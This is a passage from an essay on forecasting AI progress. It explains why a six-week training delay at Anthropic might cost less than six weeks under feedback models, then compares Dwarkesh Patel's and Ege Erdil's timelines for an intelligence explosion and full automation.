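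If everyone working on the footbridge stops for six weeks, it opens six weeks late. The structure of the AI Futures Model suggests why a six-week training delay could set AI progress back by much less than that. Researchers can keep improving the software while they wait, and the January training run can use those improvements. The company mainly loses six weeks of help from the better model.

Suppose the new model would have made research 6% faster. Without it, Anthropic needs 42 days to do work that would have taken about 39.6, so it loses 2.4 days. The 6% is only an illustration, but it shows how a six-week delay can have an effect of the size the forecasters estimated.

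Feedback alone doesn't reduce the time lost to a delay. On a feedback curve such as 16/(4 − t)², stopping everything for six weeks pushes every later date back by exactly six weeks. Stronger feedback can even increase the time lost to a training delay. If the new model would have doubled the pace of research, waiting 42 days for it would set research back by 21 days.

A project manager could also arrive at a small number by arguing that the training run, like the footbridge's foundations, isn't on the critical path, because most AI research can continue without it. But treating the run as just another task ignores its effect on the speed of all later work. To estimate that effect, the manager has to estimate how much the finished model would have helped, which turns the project forecast into a feedback forecast.

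Nobody will be able to check the estimate directly, because there is no second Anthropic that trained its model on time.

### Patel and Erdil

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By mid-November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later he published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

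If such an explosion would also bring full automation, Erdil's two numbers imply about a 20% chance in the two years to the end of 2028 and only about another 30% in the 11 or so years from then to 2040. The yearly chance therefore falls from about ten percentage points to fewer than three. He seems to give some weight to both kinds of model, the one in which the current loop runs away soon and the one in which it doesn't and the rest of the work takes much longer.

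Patel relies far more on the loop. He expects AI research to follow the same course as mathematics, so his forecast depends on success on checkable problems carrying over to the parts of research that are hard to check. METR's results on open-ended tasks give some reason to doubt that it will, although its assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI can speed up research considerably before it is good at everything.

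They may also disagree about how much each improvement helps with the next. In 2024, Erdil and his colleagues estimated that the returns to research were below the threshold for acceleration. A forecaster who expects returns that low can accept METR's twofold speed-up and still expect it to level off. Patel doesn't give a figure for the returns, but it would be hard for AI to match the best experts in every field so soon after matching the best AI researchers if each improvement helped less than the one before.

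The 2030 and 2040 forecasts may also differ partly because they predict different things. An AI could match the best expert in every field while companies still employ people for physical work, or for jobs that customers want a person to do. If that is true in 2030, Patel's forecast will have come true and Erdil's could still be right.
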